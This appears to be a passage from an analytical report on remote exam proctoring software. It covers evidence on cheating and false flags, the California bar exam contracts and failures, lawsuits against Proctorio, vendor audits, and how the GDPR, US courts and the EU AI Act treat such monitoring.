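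Dendir and Maxwell attribute the drop to cheating that the camera prevented. The gap is large enough that the camera probably deterred some cheating, but stress or differences between the classes could explain part of it. If cheating raised a student's score by 30 points, the camera would have had to stop 62 percent of the economics class from cheating to explain the whole 18.6-point gap (18.6 ÷ 30 = 0.62). That is possible, but the share would be smaller if other causes contributed.

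Fendler, Beard and Godbey list Dendir and Maxwell's study among several on unproctored exams, and write that most of these have a weak "after-the-fact" design or too few participants. Randomly assigning students in the same class to take the same exam with or without a webcam would provide better evidence. But it still wouldn't show whether any drop in scores came from deterrence or stress, unless the researchers had another way to find out who cheated.

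A larger body of research suggests a smaller effect. *What exam scores can and cannot prove* cites a meta-analysis by Steger and colleagues of 49 studies of ability tests, with more than 100,000 participants. Scores were 0.20 standard deviations higher without proctoring, or 3 points on an exam with a standard deviation of 15. The advantage was concentrated in tasks whose answers were easy to look up. This pattern fits cheating better than nerves, which should also lower proctored scores on tasks that a search engine can't solve. It also suggests that proctoring matters more for a test of facts than for an essay or a complicated problem.

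*Online proctored assessment during COVID-19* looked at grades in a Dutch economics programme and found no convincing evidence that online proctored exams made cheating easier than supervised exams on campus. Grades still depended on students' abilities and backgrounds in the expected way, and a search for suspicious grade patterns showed no increase in cheating. The result is encouraging for institutions, but isolated cheating by a few students might not have changed the grade patterns. The data also predate today's AI assistants, which can answer many more kinds of question than a search engine could in 2020.

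Bergmans and colleagues compared proctoring to a placebo. The software they tested at Twente flagged none of the six known cheats, but most of their volunteers believed that proctoring would deter people from cheating. The comparison fits Dendir and Maxwell's result, because a webcam could lower scores by preventing cheating even if the software detected nothing.

Proctoring that works as a placebo deters cheating only while students believe it works. A student who cheats successfully may tell friends, and a company that sells answers has reason to advertise its success. Bergmans and colleagues therefore advise institutions to weigh this marginal benefit against the considerable cost of the software. Their advice doesn't rule out proctoring, but it makes the automated score harder to justify, since a camera and occasional human checks might deter as many students.

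False accusations can also weaken deterrence, because deterrence depends on how much cheating raises a candidate's risk of punishment. In the invented exam used earlier, the software flags 60 percent of cheats and 10 percent of honest candidates. If the institution punishes everyone who is flagged, cheating raises the risk by 50 percentage points, from 10 percent to 60. If careful reviewers uphold every true flag but only a tenth of the false ones, cheating raises it by 59 points, from 1 percent to 60. Reviewing flags well therefore helps an institution deter cheating, as long as candidates know about the review.

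### California's purchase from ExamSoft

The State Bar of California had used ExamSoft's exam software since at least 2003. In May 2020 it signed a new five-year contract worth $3 million, and in August it added remote proctoring for the October exam for $830,000, or about $93 for each of the roughly 8,900 people who took the exam remotely. The proctoring price included identity checks, recording and an initial review of the recordings, but not the time the State Bar's staff spent on the flags.

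California law exempts contracts for licensing exams from competitive bidding, but the State Bar's procurement manual still required staff to evaluate whether the vendor offered the best value and to document their reasoning. The California State Auditor found that the manager of the ExamSoft contract had done neither. She said the State Bar wasn't sure any other vendor could meet its technical needs, but she could provide no documents to support this. The chief administrative officer said the State Bar had not enforced its policy because it already knew ExamSoft.

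The auditor also concluded that the State Bar had administered the exam appropriately. The auditor's report mentions how few of the flags led to a confirmed violation, but draws no conclusion from this about the quality of the software. A proper best-value analysis might not have led to one either, because the manual suggested methods such as checking prices online and comparing similar products, which would reveal an overpriced contract more readily than a high false positive rate.

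The State Bar bought proctoring from ExamSoft again in January 2021, this time for $1.3 million. The state's Supreme Court had ordered it to hold the February exam remotely, but the Bar could have changed how it used the software. Bloomberg Tax reported that neither California nor New York planned any major fixes. California promised more realistic practice exams and a clearer explanation that a Chapter 6 notice was not a finding of guilt. Better explanations would have spared candidates some distress, but none of the reported changes would have altered what the software flagged. The time candidates had to stay in view of the camera rose from 9.5 to 12.5 hours.

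California candidates took the bar exam remotely once more in July 2021. Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Exam Flaws Hurt 2% of Test Takers, State Finds* (2021) reported that about 31 percent had problems with how the software used their computers' memory, and about 2 percent lost time or part of their answers. The State Bar returned to in-person exams in 2022. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which supplied its multiple-choice questions, had allowed remote exams only as a pandemic exception, so the return does not show that the State Bar had turned against the software.

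The chief of the State Bar's admissions office later told the state auditor that staff had to review thousands of recordings after the three remote exams, and that the technology had not been adequate to ensure the integrity of the exam. For these reasons, the State Bar was unwilling to use it again in 2025. Part of this complaint is about false flags, since most of the recordings staff reviewed in October 2020 led to no finding. But the chief described the false flags as a burden on the State Bar, not on the test takers who were flagged.

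### The failed exam of February 2025

The State Bar went back to remote exams mainly to save money. Its admissions fund was heading for insolvency, and letting people take the exam at home would reduce the cost of renting rooms. In November 2024 it contracted with Meazure Learning, the trading name of ProctorU, to run the February 2025 exam both remotely and at test centres. The California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026) describes a selection process with some of the same faults as in 2020. The State Bar had spoken to three other vendors but had not defined its requirements or any criteria for comparing vendors.

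The State Bar also had warnings from a trial in November 2024, in which about 4,000 people took part. It received roughly 200 emails about frozen screens, error messages and other problems. Participants also complained that some proctors did not understand the rules. Meazure Learning blamed the participants' computers and lack of preparation. The State Bar raised the computer requirements and held a practice exam, but did not test the company's servers itself.

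The same problems recurred in the real exam. Of the nearly 2,700 people who answered a survey question about technical problems, 53 percent reported crashes and 57 percent reported freezes. More than two-thirds said they could not copy and paste, which mattered because many had drafted parts of their answers in a separate notepad. Nearly 1,100 people said their proctors seemed untrained. People who had problems may have been more likely to answer the survey, but about two-thirds of all test takers responded, so the problems were widespread.

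This failure was mainly technical and administrative, unlike the false flags of 2020. It shows what can go wrong when an institution relies on a vendor's assurances, but offers little evidence of how accurately software detects cheating. The two exams are still worth comparing because the State Bar responded to them so differently.

| | October 2020 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main harm | Flags and notices for people later cleared | Crashes, missing tools and confused proctors |
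| Who bore it | About 430 people with notices, most of them later cleared | A large share of about 4,200 test takers |
| What the State Bar offered | A chance for each person to contest the notice | Refunds, fee waivers and adjusted scores |
| Auditor's view of how it ran the exam | Appropriate | Poorly implemented |

The adjustments raised the pass rate in 2025 from an estimated 36 percent to 65 percent. The exam cost the State Bar $5.1 million before legal costs, and the State Bar lost at least another $4 million in revenue. Between 2022 and 2024, it had spent an average of $7.7 million a year on two exams. Its response was larger than its response to the Chapter 6 notices partly because the harm was larger. But the 2025 failures also affected thousands of people at once, and nobody could suspect them of having caused the problem by cheating. They could compare experiences and complain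 together, while someone with a Chapter 6 notice had to deal with it alone.

The State Bar of California sued Meazure Learning in May 2025. Its amended complaint alleged that internal documents showed the vendor making promises it knew it could not keep. The two sides settled in July 2026, and the company agreed to pay $5.25 million and waive an unpaid $1.36 million invoice, according to the State Bar. ABA Journal's *California State Bar settles suit with vendor over troubled exam* reports that neither side admitted wrongdoing.

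Test takers also sued the company. Law360's *$1.35M Class Deal Reached Over Botched Calif. Bar Exam* describes a proposed settlement of $1.35 million that requires the company to complete quality checks before it proctors future bar exams. Divided equally among everyone who took the exam, the money would come to about $320 each, before any legal fees.

In January 2026, the State Bar approved a formal rubric for comparing vendors. It covers reliability under load, adequate support staffing, data security and past performance, among other things, all of which would have been useful in 2024. But the auditor's summary of the rubric includes nothing about how often a vendor flags honest candidates, so a vendor could apparently score well and still repeat the problem of 2020.

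### Do institutions leave because of missed cheats or false accusations?

If missed cheating harms institutions more than false accusations do, they should be quicker to drop the software for missing cheats than for accusing honest people. Some recent decisions fit this prediction. ACCA, the accountancy body, moved its scheduled exams to test centres from March 2026, except in countries where it has no centres, citing the security of remote exams. City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears* quotes ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, as saying that the sophistication of cheating was outpacing the available safeguards and had reached a "tipping point".

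ACCA still considers remote exams secure enough to offer where students have no test centre, which shows that security was not its only concern. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales faces a similar threat and had also reported increasing cheating, but City AM notes that it still allowed some online exams. Institutions concerned about cheating can therefore make different decisions, and dropping remote exams is easier for one that already has centres in more than 90 countries.

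ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* links the LSAT's August 2026 move to test centres with cheating services in mainland China. Krinsky's *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security* also gives security as the main reason, but adds that most of the technical and proctoring problems that kept test takers from finishing affected people testing at home.

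Krinsky gives another reason for the move, so it was not purely a response to missed cheating. The Law School Admission Council sometimes holds back a score while it checks for misconduct, which can cause long delays. Remote test takers were about 40 percent of the total but had the majority of the holds, so their rate was more than one and a half times that of people at test centres. Some of those holds presumably caught cheats and others delayed honest people, but Krinsky does not give the numbers.

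Neither decision was a judgment about automated flags, because the LSAT used live human proctors, and ACCA's and Krinsky's explanations are about remote exams in general. The closest match to the prediction is California's refusal to reuse ExamSoft, which was based on both doubts about security and complaints about the workload.

In early 2021, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign announced that it would not renew its emergency contract with Proctorio after the summer. Inside Higher Ed reported that administrators cited "significant accessibility concerns", along with privacy, data security and equity. The Campus Faculty Association's *CFA Statement on Proctorio* (2021) credits the decision to pressure from the graduate employees' union and hundreds of undergraduates. That pressure may well have mattered, but the association supported the campaign and had reason to emphasise its success.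 Diverse: Issues In Higher Education reported that the university was looking into longer-term options for remote proctoring.

The University of Colorado Boulder adopted Proctorio across its campus in 2020. An engineering working group recommended against it because of privacy concerns and the technology's invasiveness, and in 2021 the provost asked a faculty committee whether the university still needed a campus-wide licence. The university's *Online Proctoring Needs Assessment* states that questions about equity, accessibility and transparency had complicated the software's use. But the university's business school chose to keep Proctorio for 2024–25, and the university continued to recommend it to departments that bought their own licences.

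These cases show that institutions sometimes limit the software for reasons of fairness. They are weaker evidence that false accusations drive such decisions, because concerns about accessibility, equity and privacy cover much more than wrongful accusations. A student may object to a camera in the bedroom even if the software never flags anyone. These concerns also affect whole groups of students, who can organise a petition, whereas wrongly accused students are fewer and often want to keep the accusation private.

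AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) reports that universities are avoiding software that tries to identify AI-written text, even though chatbots have made cheating easier. False accusations are a plausible reason. *What exam scores can and cannot prove* cites a 2023 test by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of essays by non-native English speakers. It also cites a test of 14 detectors in which about half of AI-written passages escaped detection after someone edited or paraphrased them. A university could reject the software for either reason, so the trend alone does not show that the motive was to protect honest students.

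The clearest example of a withdrawal partly over false accusations is ProctorU, a vendor that in 2021 stopped selling AI proctoring without human review. Unlike a university that drops proctoring, ProctorU could sell human review as the solution.

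## Why outsiders could rarely check the software

Institutions bought and dropped proctoring software without reliable figures on how often it was wrong. Vendors did not publish error rates, and no single party had all four things an outsider needed to measure them.

| What an independent check needs | Who had it | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The software, or its flags and scores | The vendor, and each institution for its own exams | Secret scoring, licence terms, deleted recordings |
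| The truth about who cheated | Usually only the candidates | Cheats have no reason to confess, and reviewers miss many of them |
| Candidates' race, disability or other group | The candidates and, in part, the institution | Institutions rarely linked this information to flags |
| Freedom to publish | Researchers and critics with no ties to the vendor | Little access, and the risk of a lawsuit |

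Even vendors, who had the most data, could not have done a complete check alone. Proctorio told the US senators who questioned it that its software does not, by default, need information that identifies a candidate. The company could know that a recording had six flags, then, without knowing whether the candidate was Black or had ADHD. The university might know the candidate's race and diagnosis, but it would not know whether the candidate had cheated.

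Duolingo, which both sets and proctors its English test, comes closest to having all the data needed for a check. Belzak and colleagues could compare proctors' decisions by test takers' nationality, gender and age, and they published the result. But they did not know which test takers had broken the rules.

### Barriers to getting the evidence

Researchers could measure the software's errors without knowing its secret scoring formula if they could run a set of test recordings through it and read the scores. But vendors sell to institutions, so a researcher outside an institution usually can't set up an exam.

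Software licences commonly forbid reverse engineering (taking a program apart to work out how it functions), and researchers who do it anyway risk being sued. Burgess and colleagues reverse-engineered the exam programs installed on candidates' computers but left the vendors' servers alone because of legal and ethical concerns, so they could not examine anything the vendors calculated there. Contracts can also restrict an institution's own staff. In its lawsuit against a critic at the University of British Columbia (UBC), described below, Proctorio alleged that he had broken a confidentiality agreement between the company and his employer, according to EFF.

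Recordings may also disappear before anyone studies them. In *Responding to Senators*, ExamSoft's chief executive, Sebastian Vos, wrote that the company automatically deletes a candidate's video after one year, though the institution can download it first. Under that rule, the videos from California's October 2020 bar exam would have been gone by October 2021 unless the State Bar had saved them. ProctorU (2020) told the senators that its clients decide how long to keep recordings. It deleted some within days and kept none for more than two years.

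Early deletion protects candidates' privacy, and EFF objected that even two years was too long to keep biometric data. An institution could serve both privacy and oversight fairly well by counting flags, reviews and outcomes before deleting the video. The counts would not let anyone re-examine a disputed recording, but they would keep a record of error patterns.

Those counts would also have to be broken down by group. A university may keep records of race and disability accommodations in one database and proctoring results in another, and it has little incentive to combine them if doing so could expose it to complaints. At Louisville, the researchers had to classify students' skin tone themselves.

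### Three ways around the barriers

Researchers found ways to obtain some of the missing evidence, but each method left something out.

| Method | What it provided | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting instructors' reports, as at Louisville | Flags from real exams, by skin tone | Who cheated, and how often flags led to accusations |
| Staging an exam, as at Twente | Students known to be cheating or honest | Precise error rates, or differences between groups |
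| Testing public face models | Errors on thousands of faces, by race | How often those errors became flags |

The results can't simply be combined, because the instructors' reports came from Respondus Monitor, the staged exam used Proctorio, and Burgess and colleagues studied the face recognition in ExamSoft's program. A detector's errors in one product do not show how another product turns its own detector's errors into flags.

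All three methods also required access that the researchers were lucky to have. The Louisville and Twente researchers worked at universities where they could use the software. Burgess and colleagues could test ExamSoft's face recognition only because the company had used a free, public model, and Satheesan relied on a similar link between Proctorio and OpenCV, which Motherboard reported. That method fails if a vendor trains its own models, as Respondus now does. In-house models may be more accurate, but outsiders cannot download them to check.

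### Proctorio's lawsuit against Ian Linkletter

Ian Linkletter, a learning technology specialist at UBC, began criticising Proctorio publicly in June 2020. According to the Court of Appeal for British Columbia's *Linkletter v. Proctorio, Incorporated* (2023), he set up a test course with no students and named himself as its instructor to learn more about the software. This gave him access to Proctorio's training videos. The videos were on YouTube but unlisted, so only people with the links could watch them. In August, he tweeted links to seven of them.

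Proctorio disabled the links and sued Linkletter on 1 September for breach of confidence and copyright infringement. A day later, without notifying him, it obtained a temporary injunction that stopped him from downloading or sharing information from its online platform.

Linkletter argued that Proctorio's lawsuit was a SLAPP, a suit meant to silence public criticism, and asked the court to dismiss it under a provincial law against such suits. Linkletter (2021) reported that the court had stopped Proctorio from extending the case to his private communications. In March 2022, the judge dismissed two of the company's claims and narrowed the injunction, but allowed the rest to continue. The Court of Appeal unanimously upheld that decision in April 2023. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal in January 2024 and ordered Linkletter to pay costs (*Ian Linkletter v. Proctorio,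 Incorporated*, 2024).

Linkletter had lost his attempt to end the case early, but no court had found him liable. No trial judgment appears to have followed.

Accounts of his tweets differ. *Proctorio asserts legal claim to protect confidential and copyrighted content* (2024), by Fasken, the law firm that represented the company, says he tweeted screenshots of confidential training materials. The appeal judgment is mainly about links. It mentions one screenshot, of a page showing that the links no longer worked, and the first judge had dismissed the copyright claim over it.

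Proctorio argued that sharing the videos could help students cheat and competitors copy its product. The judge considered both risks only theoretical, partly because much of the information was already public in scattered form. But he accepted that Linkletter had harmed the company by weakening the separation between what it shows instructors and what it shows students. He rejected the claim that the lawsuit was meant to suppress legitimate criticism, because Linkletter could still express his views without sharing the videos.

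That leaves critics free to give opinions, but it can make a factual claim harder to prove. If a critic says that Proctorio tells instructors to treat a certain movement as suspicious, readers may reasonably want to see the instruction. Even if the training videos were public, they would be a poor substitute for an accuracy test because they would not show how many honest candidates the software flags.

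### Erik Johnson's lawsuit against Proctorio

Erik Johnson, the Miami University student who helped start the petition mentioned earlier, examined Proctorio's software because his instructors used it. He tweeted criticism with links to short excerpts of its code and a screenshot from a video about how the software captures images of students' rooms. Proctorio sent Twitter takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law under which websites remove material after a copyright complaint. Twitter removed the posts, then restored them after Johnson challenged the notices.

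In April 2021, the EFF sued Proctorio on Johnson's behalf in federal court in Arizona (EFF, 2021). It asked the court to rule that the posts were fair use, an exception to copyright that covers some criticism and research, and to hold Proctorio responsible for sending the notices in bad faith. Proctorio countersued, claiming among other things that Johnson's advocacy had damaged its reputation and interfered with its business.

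The two sides settled about a year later. According to EFF, both dropped their claims and the tweets stayed online. EFF called this a victory for fair use, but because of the settlement, no court ruled on whether the posts were fair use or whether the notices had been sent in bad faith. Johnson's case therefore set no precedent for other researchers who wanted to publish code excerpts.

In a joint statement included in Proctorio's *Legal Update*, Johnson accepted that some of his comments had been imprecise and lacked context. Both sides acknowledged that some face and gaze detection algorithms work less accurately for people of colour. They also said that Johnson's description of Proctorio's algorithms as "racist" was misleading and relied on "a flawed blog post", a reference to Satheesan's test. Proctorio later attributed that phrase to both Satheesan and Johnson, but only Johnson and the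 company's chief executive, Mike Olsen, signed the statement. Because the statement was negotiated to end a lawsuit, it is also weak evidence about the quality of Satheesan's test, which readers can judge better from the test's method and images.

According to the joint statement, Johnson lost access to the software because his investigations triggered an automatic ban, which Proctorio later offered to lift. Such bans may prevent people from tampering with exams, but they can also lock out a researcher without anyone at the company deciding to.

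### What vendors told the senators

On 3 December 2020, six Democratic senators led by Richard Blumenthal wrote to ask ExamSoft, Proctorio and ProctorU how they ensured that their monitoring was accurate for people with different physical characteristics and disabilities, and how they measured that accuracy. *Wyden Calls For Virtual Exam Software Companies to Improve Equity*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, mentions reports that students of colour and students wearing headscarves had been temporarily locked out of exams.

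None of the companies gave an error rate for any group in their replies. According to Vos' summary, ExamSoft replied that it was "committed to ensure accuracy" and that by default an identification problem did not keep anyone out of an exam. This default reduces the harm of a matching failure but doesn't show how often one occurs.

ProctorU reported fewer than 15 inquiries about facial recognition from 4.4 million tests in 2020, and said that most involved a technical fault it had since fixed. Its internal investigation found no link to race or gender. But inquiries are a poor measure of errors, because candidates may not complain if a human proctor solves the problem and lets them continue. If recognition had failed in one test in 1,000, there would have been 4,400 failures, and 15 inquiries would mean that only about one failure in 300 led to a complaint.

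Proctorio wrote that it had "not verified a single instance" in which monitoring was less accurate because of a student's physical characteristics. It also argued that it could hardly have succeeded in countries such as India, Nigeria and Kenya if its product had race-based defects. Commercial success in those countries is some evidence that the software was usable, but weak evidence that it was equally accurate across races. If nearly all of an institution's candidates have dark skin, staff have few lighter-skinned candidates to compare them with and might take a high rate of missed faces as normal.

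The letters had some effect, though not on accuracy figures. All Global News' *Senator Calls for Transparency in Exam Proctoring Technology* reported that legislators still thought the companies were not transparent enough. Wyden got ProctorU to accept an independent security audit of its LSAT software, according to Biometric Update's *3 proctoring app makers fidget as they are tested*. A security audit can find flaws that expose candidates' computers to attack, but it does not measure false accusations.

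ProctorU decided to stop selling AI-only proctoring five months after its reply. EFF thought that criticism of the industry had contributed to the decision, while the company cited inconsistent review by institutions.

### The complaint to the attorney general

On 9 December 2020, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, asked the attorney general of the District of Columbia to investigate Respondus, ProctorU, Proctorio, Examity and Honorlock. In its complaint, summarised in *In re Online Test Proctoring Companies* (2020), EPIC accused the companies of collecting too much personal data and relying on "opaque, unproven, and potentially biased AI analysis". It also threatened to sue them if they did not change their practices.

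EPIC's request for an investigation could have revealed more than the senators' letters, because an attorney general who investigates can demand internal documents. A lawyer for EPIC told Vice (*Privacy group asks for investigation into software that spies on students*) that enforcement would be "pathbreaking" for other cases about secret algorithms. No public enforcement action appears to have followed.

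### Audits that vendors paid for

Proctorio told the senators that outside experts were already examining its software. In September 2020 it had hired BABL AI, a consulting firm, to advise on a new version of its face detection, audit the finished version and assess its impact. Proctorio expected usable results by the end of the spring 2021 semester. BABL AI had access that other outsiders lacked, but it would be auditing a product it had helped to develop.

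Besides the claim of "no measurable bias" quoted earlier, Proctorio has said that an audit found "no significant bias". Without the number of faces tested and the error rate for each group, readers can't tell whether the differences were tiny or the test was too small to detect them. Sharing the reports with partner institutions helps them choose a product but doesn't help the candidates who have to use it. In the Dutch case, VU Amsterdam could not rely on the vendor's audit because nobody could inspect it.

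Proctorio also commissioned My Blind Spot, a non-profit consultancy, to audit the accessibility of its software. Such an audit examines whether disabled people can use the software, for example with a screen reader, but not how often it flags them. BABL AI and My Blind Spot were also supposed to identify settings that might falsely flag disabled candidates, but no results of that work appear to be public.

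BABL AI did publish a summary of an audit for another company, HackerRank, which sells coding tests to employers and uses webcam images to look for cheating. *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* (2024) followed the requirements of a New York City law on automated hiring tools, which requires employers to publish a summary of a bias audit. HackerRank ran the bias tests itself, and BABL AI checked its methods and evidence.

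The software flags a candidate if it finds no face in 90 percent of the images from a session, several faces in one image, or different faces at different times. HackerRank tested it on photographs from FairFace, the same public collection that Satheesan had used. It reported that the proportion of images that passed without a flag, rounded to three decimal places, was 1.000 in every race and gender group, so the software flagged at most about one image in 2,000.

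This was mainly a test of face detection. It used single photographs, so it could not measure flags from whole exam sessions, and it did not examine accusations or disability. The summary gives no results on whether the software raises a flag when a candidate really is missing. A faulty detector that detected a face in every picture, even one of an empty chair, would have achieved the same perfect result.

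The data also have problems. HackerRank said it drew 100 images per category, but the results list 8,000 samples each for Asian men and Asian women, and 2,000 for every other combination of race and gender. BABL AI passed the company but warned that the amount and quality of the test data were limited.

Still, if HackerRank's figures are right, software can find nearly every face in FairFace despite the cartoons and people hiding their faces that Proctorio said made the dataset unsuitable. The figures don't refute Proctorio's other point, that webcam images would make a more realistic test.

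### Which reasons for secrecy also rule out error rates?

Vendors have legitimate reasons to keep some information private. Candidates could use exact thresholds to avoid detection, competitors could copy code, and recordings show people in their homes. But these reasons weigh much more heavily against some kinds of disclosure than others.

| Reason for secrecy | Publishing code and thresholds | Confidential audit | Publishing error rates |
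|---|---|---|---|
| Exam security | Strong objection | Weak objection | Weak for false positives, stronger for missed cheats |
| Trade secrets | Strong objection | Weak objection | Weak objection |
| Privacy of recordings | Does not apply | Requires consent or other safeguards | Weak, except for very small groups |

Exam security and trade secrets are poor reasons to refuse an audit, because an auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement, as BABL AI presumably did. Privacy is a more serious problem. ProctorU told the senators that institutions own the recordings and that it uses them only to run and proctor exams, so an auditor might need permission from both institutions and candidates. Researchers could avoid this by recording paid volunteers, as researchers at Twente did.

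Published error rates reveal much less. A competitor could not rebuild a detector from the fact that it wrongly flags 10 percent of honest candidates, and a cheat would learn nothing useful from it. Publishing the share of cheats who escape is riskier. If the software catches almost no cheats, as the Twente experiment suggested, announcing this could destroy whatever deterrent effect it has. A vendor could therefore reasonably publish its false positive rates but tell only institutions what share of cheats it catches. Institutions that knew the software caught few cheats would have to decide whether to keep using it as a bluff.

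Proctorio told the senators that it had posted the results of one sensitive audit, a 2020 security assessment of its software and servers, on its public website. A report on security weaknesses would seem at least as useful to an attacker as a table of false positive rates by skin tone.

EFF proposed that every vendor publish how many videos people review and how many flags they dismiss at each stage. Outsiders could use these counts without access to code or recordings, and California's counts showed how informative they can be. The counts would not reveal missed cheating, and a dismissed flag is not always a false one. They would also not show differences between groups unless institutions added information about their candidates.

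Vendors had enough exams to study. Proctorio reported 20 million exams during the pandemic, according to EFF. A random sample of one in 5,000 would have produced 4,000 recordings, about 11 times the number of students in the Louisville study.

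## What the law requires and what oversight would have caught

Courts and regulators in several countries have ruled on remote proctoring since 2020. Most decided whether an institution may film a candidate's room or analyse a face. Few had to decide whether the software's flags were correct, so a wrongly flagged candidate has few rulings to rely on. The EU's AI Act will change part of this from December 2027.

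### The Bocconi case and the reach of data protection law

In September 2021, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 for how it had used Respondus in remote exams. *No biometric surveillance for Italian students during exams* (2021), published by the European digital rights network EDRi, explains that the university had not told students enough about what happened to their data. It also had no legal basis for processing biometric data, meaning measurements of the body or behaviour that can identify a person.

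Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lists the provisions that Bocconi broke, including those on transparency, collecting no more data than necessary, storage periods, impact assessments and sending data outside the EU. The list includes neither the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate nor its rule on automated decisions. A university could comply with or break most of the listed provisions regardless of how often its software flagged honest students.

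Even the accuracy requirement would be hard to apply to a flag. A log entry can accurately record that a candidate looked away at 10:42 and still lead to a false accusation, because the mistake is in inferring that the candidate cheated.

Bocconi's case continued in the courts for years. According to the official summary of the Corte di Cassazione's *Ordinanza n. 12967 del 13/05/2024* (2024), Italy's supreme court ruled in May 2024 that proctoring software processes biometric data when it analyses a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, highlights anomalies and produces a video or photo that allows or confirms identification. This applies even if a person checks the output later. A Milan court sided with the Garante again in November 2025. The vendor Constructor puts the final fine at €150,000 in *How to Run Exam Monitoring in Italy Without Getting Fined*.

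Italian universities may still supervise remote exams. Mulassano's *Testing and distance learning* summarises the Garante's guidance, which lets universities record video and sound but not extract biometric data. They also may not use software that analyses body movements or typing unless they have a specific legal basis. The Garante prefers tools that block other windows without keeping a record of what the candidate does.

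A university that follows this guidance can't calculate a suspicion score from gaze and keystrokes. Privacy law would then prevent false positives from such scores, even if nobody had measured how common they were. People would have to supervise the exams instead. In its exam privacy notice, Bocconi University (2025) describes remote oral exams as exceptional. Students take them in front of the instructor and a witness, and must show the room and an identity card.

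Asking candidates for consent does not get around the rule. In Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 29 gennaio 2026* (2026), the authority ruled against e-Campus, an online university that had used face recognition to check attendance at its teacher-training classes. Students who refused could not take the course. The university argued that they were free to enrol elsewhere, but the Garante replied that a choice between competing providers does not make consent free. e-Campus received a €50,000 fine, according to MLex's *Italian university receives €50,000 fine for data protection violation*. The case was about attendance, not exams, but a candidate who must accept monitoring to sit a compulsory exam is no freer to refuse.

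Other European decisions permitted proctoring. In June 2020, a court in Amsterdam let the University of Amsterdam use Proctorio, accepting that supervising exams was part of the university's public task. *From data subjects to data suspects*, which collected the first three years of European decisions, found that outcomes depended on the features each institution had used. It concludes that data protection and equality law mostly helped against the most intrusive kinds of proctoring. But a less intrusive system is not necessarily more accurate, and one that records only keystrokes could be wrong more often than one that films the whole room.

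### When a person signs off on a score

The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. Where exceptions apply, people generally still have a right to human intervention and to contest the decision. Vendors usually argue in their defence that a person at the institution decides, in which case this rule would not cover proctoring.

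SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, made much the same argument after a bank refused someone a loan because of its score. The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because SCHUFA could say it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain how the score was calculated.

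The judgment's reasoning applies fairly well to proctoring. If an instructor glances at the marked moments and then gives a zero to everyone with a high suspicion score, the score has in effect decided the outcome. The judgment matters most where human review is this minimal. The same argument would be weak against California's review, because staff there discarded most of the flags.

No EU court appears to have applied the judgment to a suspicion score. A candidate who asked a court to do so would struggle to prove how much the reviewer relied on the score, because only the institution knows how long the reviewer watched and what else was on the screen. Winning would bring a proper human review, but that would help only if the recording contained enough to clear the candidate.

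### Room scans and face scans in US courts

Aaron Ogletree, a chemistry student at Cleveland State University in Ohio, had to show his bedroom to the webcam before an exam in February 2021. He objected that he had no time to put away confidential documents lying around, but he complied. The scan took a minute at most. In August 2022, a federal judge ruled in *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* that the scan was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches.

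The legal test depended partly on how well the scans worked, and the judge found that the university used them too inconsistently to show that they were uniquely effective at protecting exams. Few judges in other proctoring cases have come this close to asking whether a measure catches cheats. The question arose here only because the university had to justify the intrusion; nobody had accused Ogletree of cheating. The ruling also has limited reach, because the Fourth Amendment does not bind private universities and a trial court's decision does not bind other courts.

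Illinois's biometric data law requires companies to give written notice and obtain a written release before they scan the geometry of someone's face, and it lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Students sued both vendors and universities. Federal judges dismissed suits against Northwestern, Bradley and DePaul because the law exempts certain financial institutions, and the judges counted universities that handle student loans among them. Vendors had no such exemption, and in 2022 a judge allowed claims against Respondus to proceed.

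A student can win under the Illinois law without showing that the software made a mistake. If the vendor collected the right signature, a student whom the software wrongly flagged has no claim under that law. US law also requires public universities to give accused students notice and a chance to respond before a serious penalty. That duty concerns the procedure in each case, so a university can fulfil it for every accused student without learning that most of its flags are wrong.

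### Exam monitoring as a high-risk use of AI

The EU's AI Act instead regulates certain products before anyone uses them. Annex III lists uses that count as "high-risk", and point 3(d) covers AI intended to monitor and detect prohibited behaviour during tests at educational institutions. High-risk systems are legal, but the vendor must assess their risks, test them against measures chosen in advance, examine their data for bias and state their accuracy in the instructions. The institution must assign trained people with real authority to oversee the system, and must keep its logs for at least six months.

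On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The consultation ran until 23 July, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) notes that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. As of early December, it does not appear to have adopted one. The guidelines will not be binding, and the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) leave the authoritative interpretation to the EU Court of Justice.

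The section on exams in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers tests that count towards a grade, whether candidates take them online or in a hall, and whether the software analyses them live or afterwards. It doesn't cover checking homework for plagiarism. The draft classifies a system by its purpose, so a vendor can't make it low-risk merely by requiring a person to confirm the result, which is the vendors' main defence.

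The draft then gives two questionable examples of exam software that would be exempt. In one, a human proctor becomes suspicious because a student keeps looking away or types oddly, and asks an AI system whether the behaviour is consistent with cheating. The Commission treats the system's answer as improving the result of a "previously completed human activity".

But the proctor's work isn't complete, because they are still deciding whether to take the matter further. If the AI system examines the same glances that worried the proctor, it adds no independent evidence, though its report may look like a second opinion. The exemption also conflicts with another passage of the draft, which warns that AI used in education will often profile people. The Act never exempts systems that do this, and software that compares a student's keystrokes and mouse movements with those of known cheats seems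 to profile the student.

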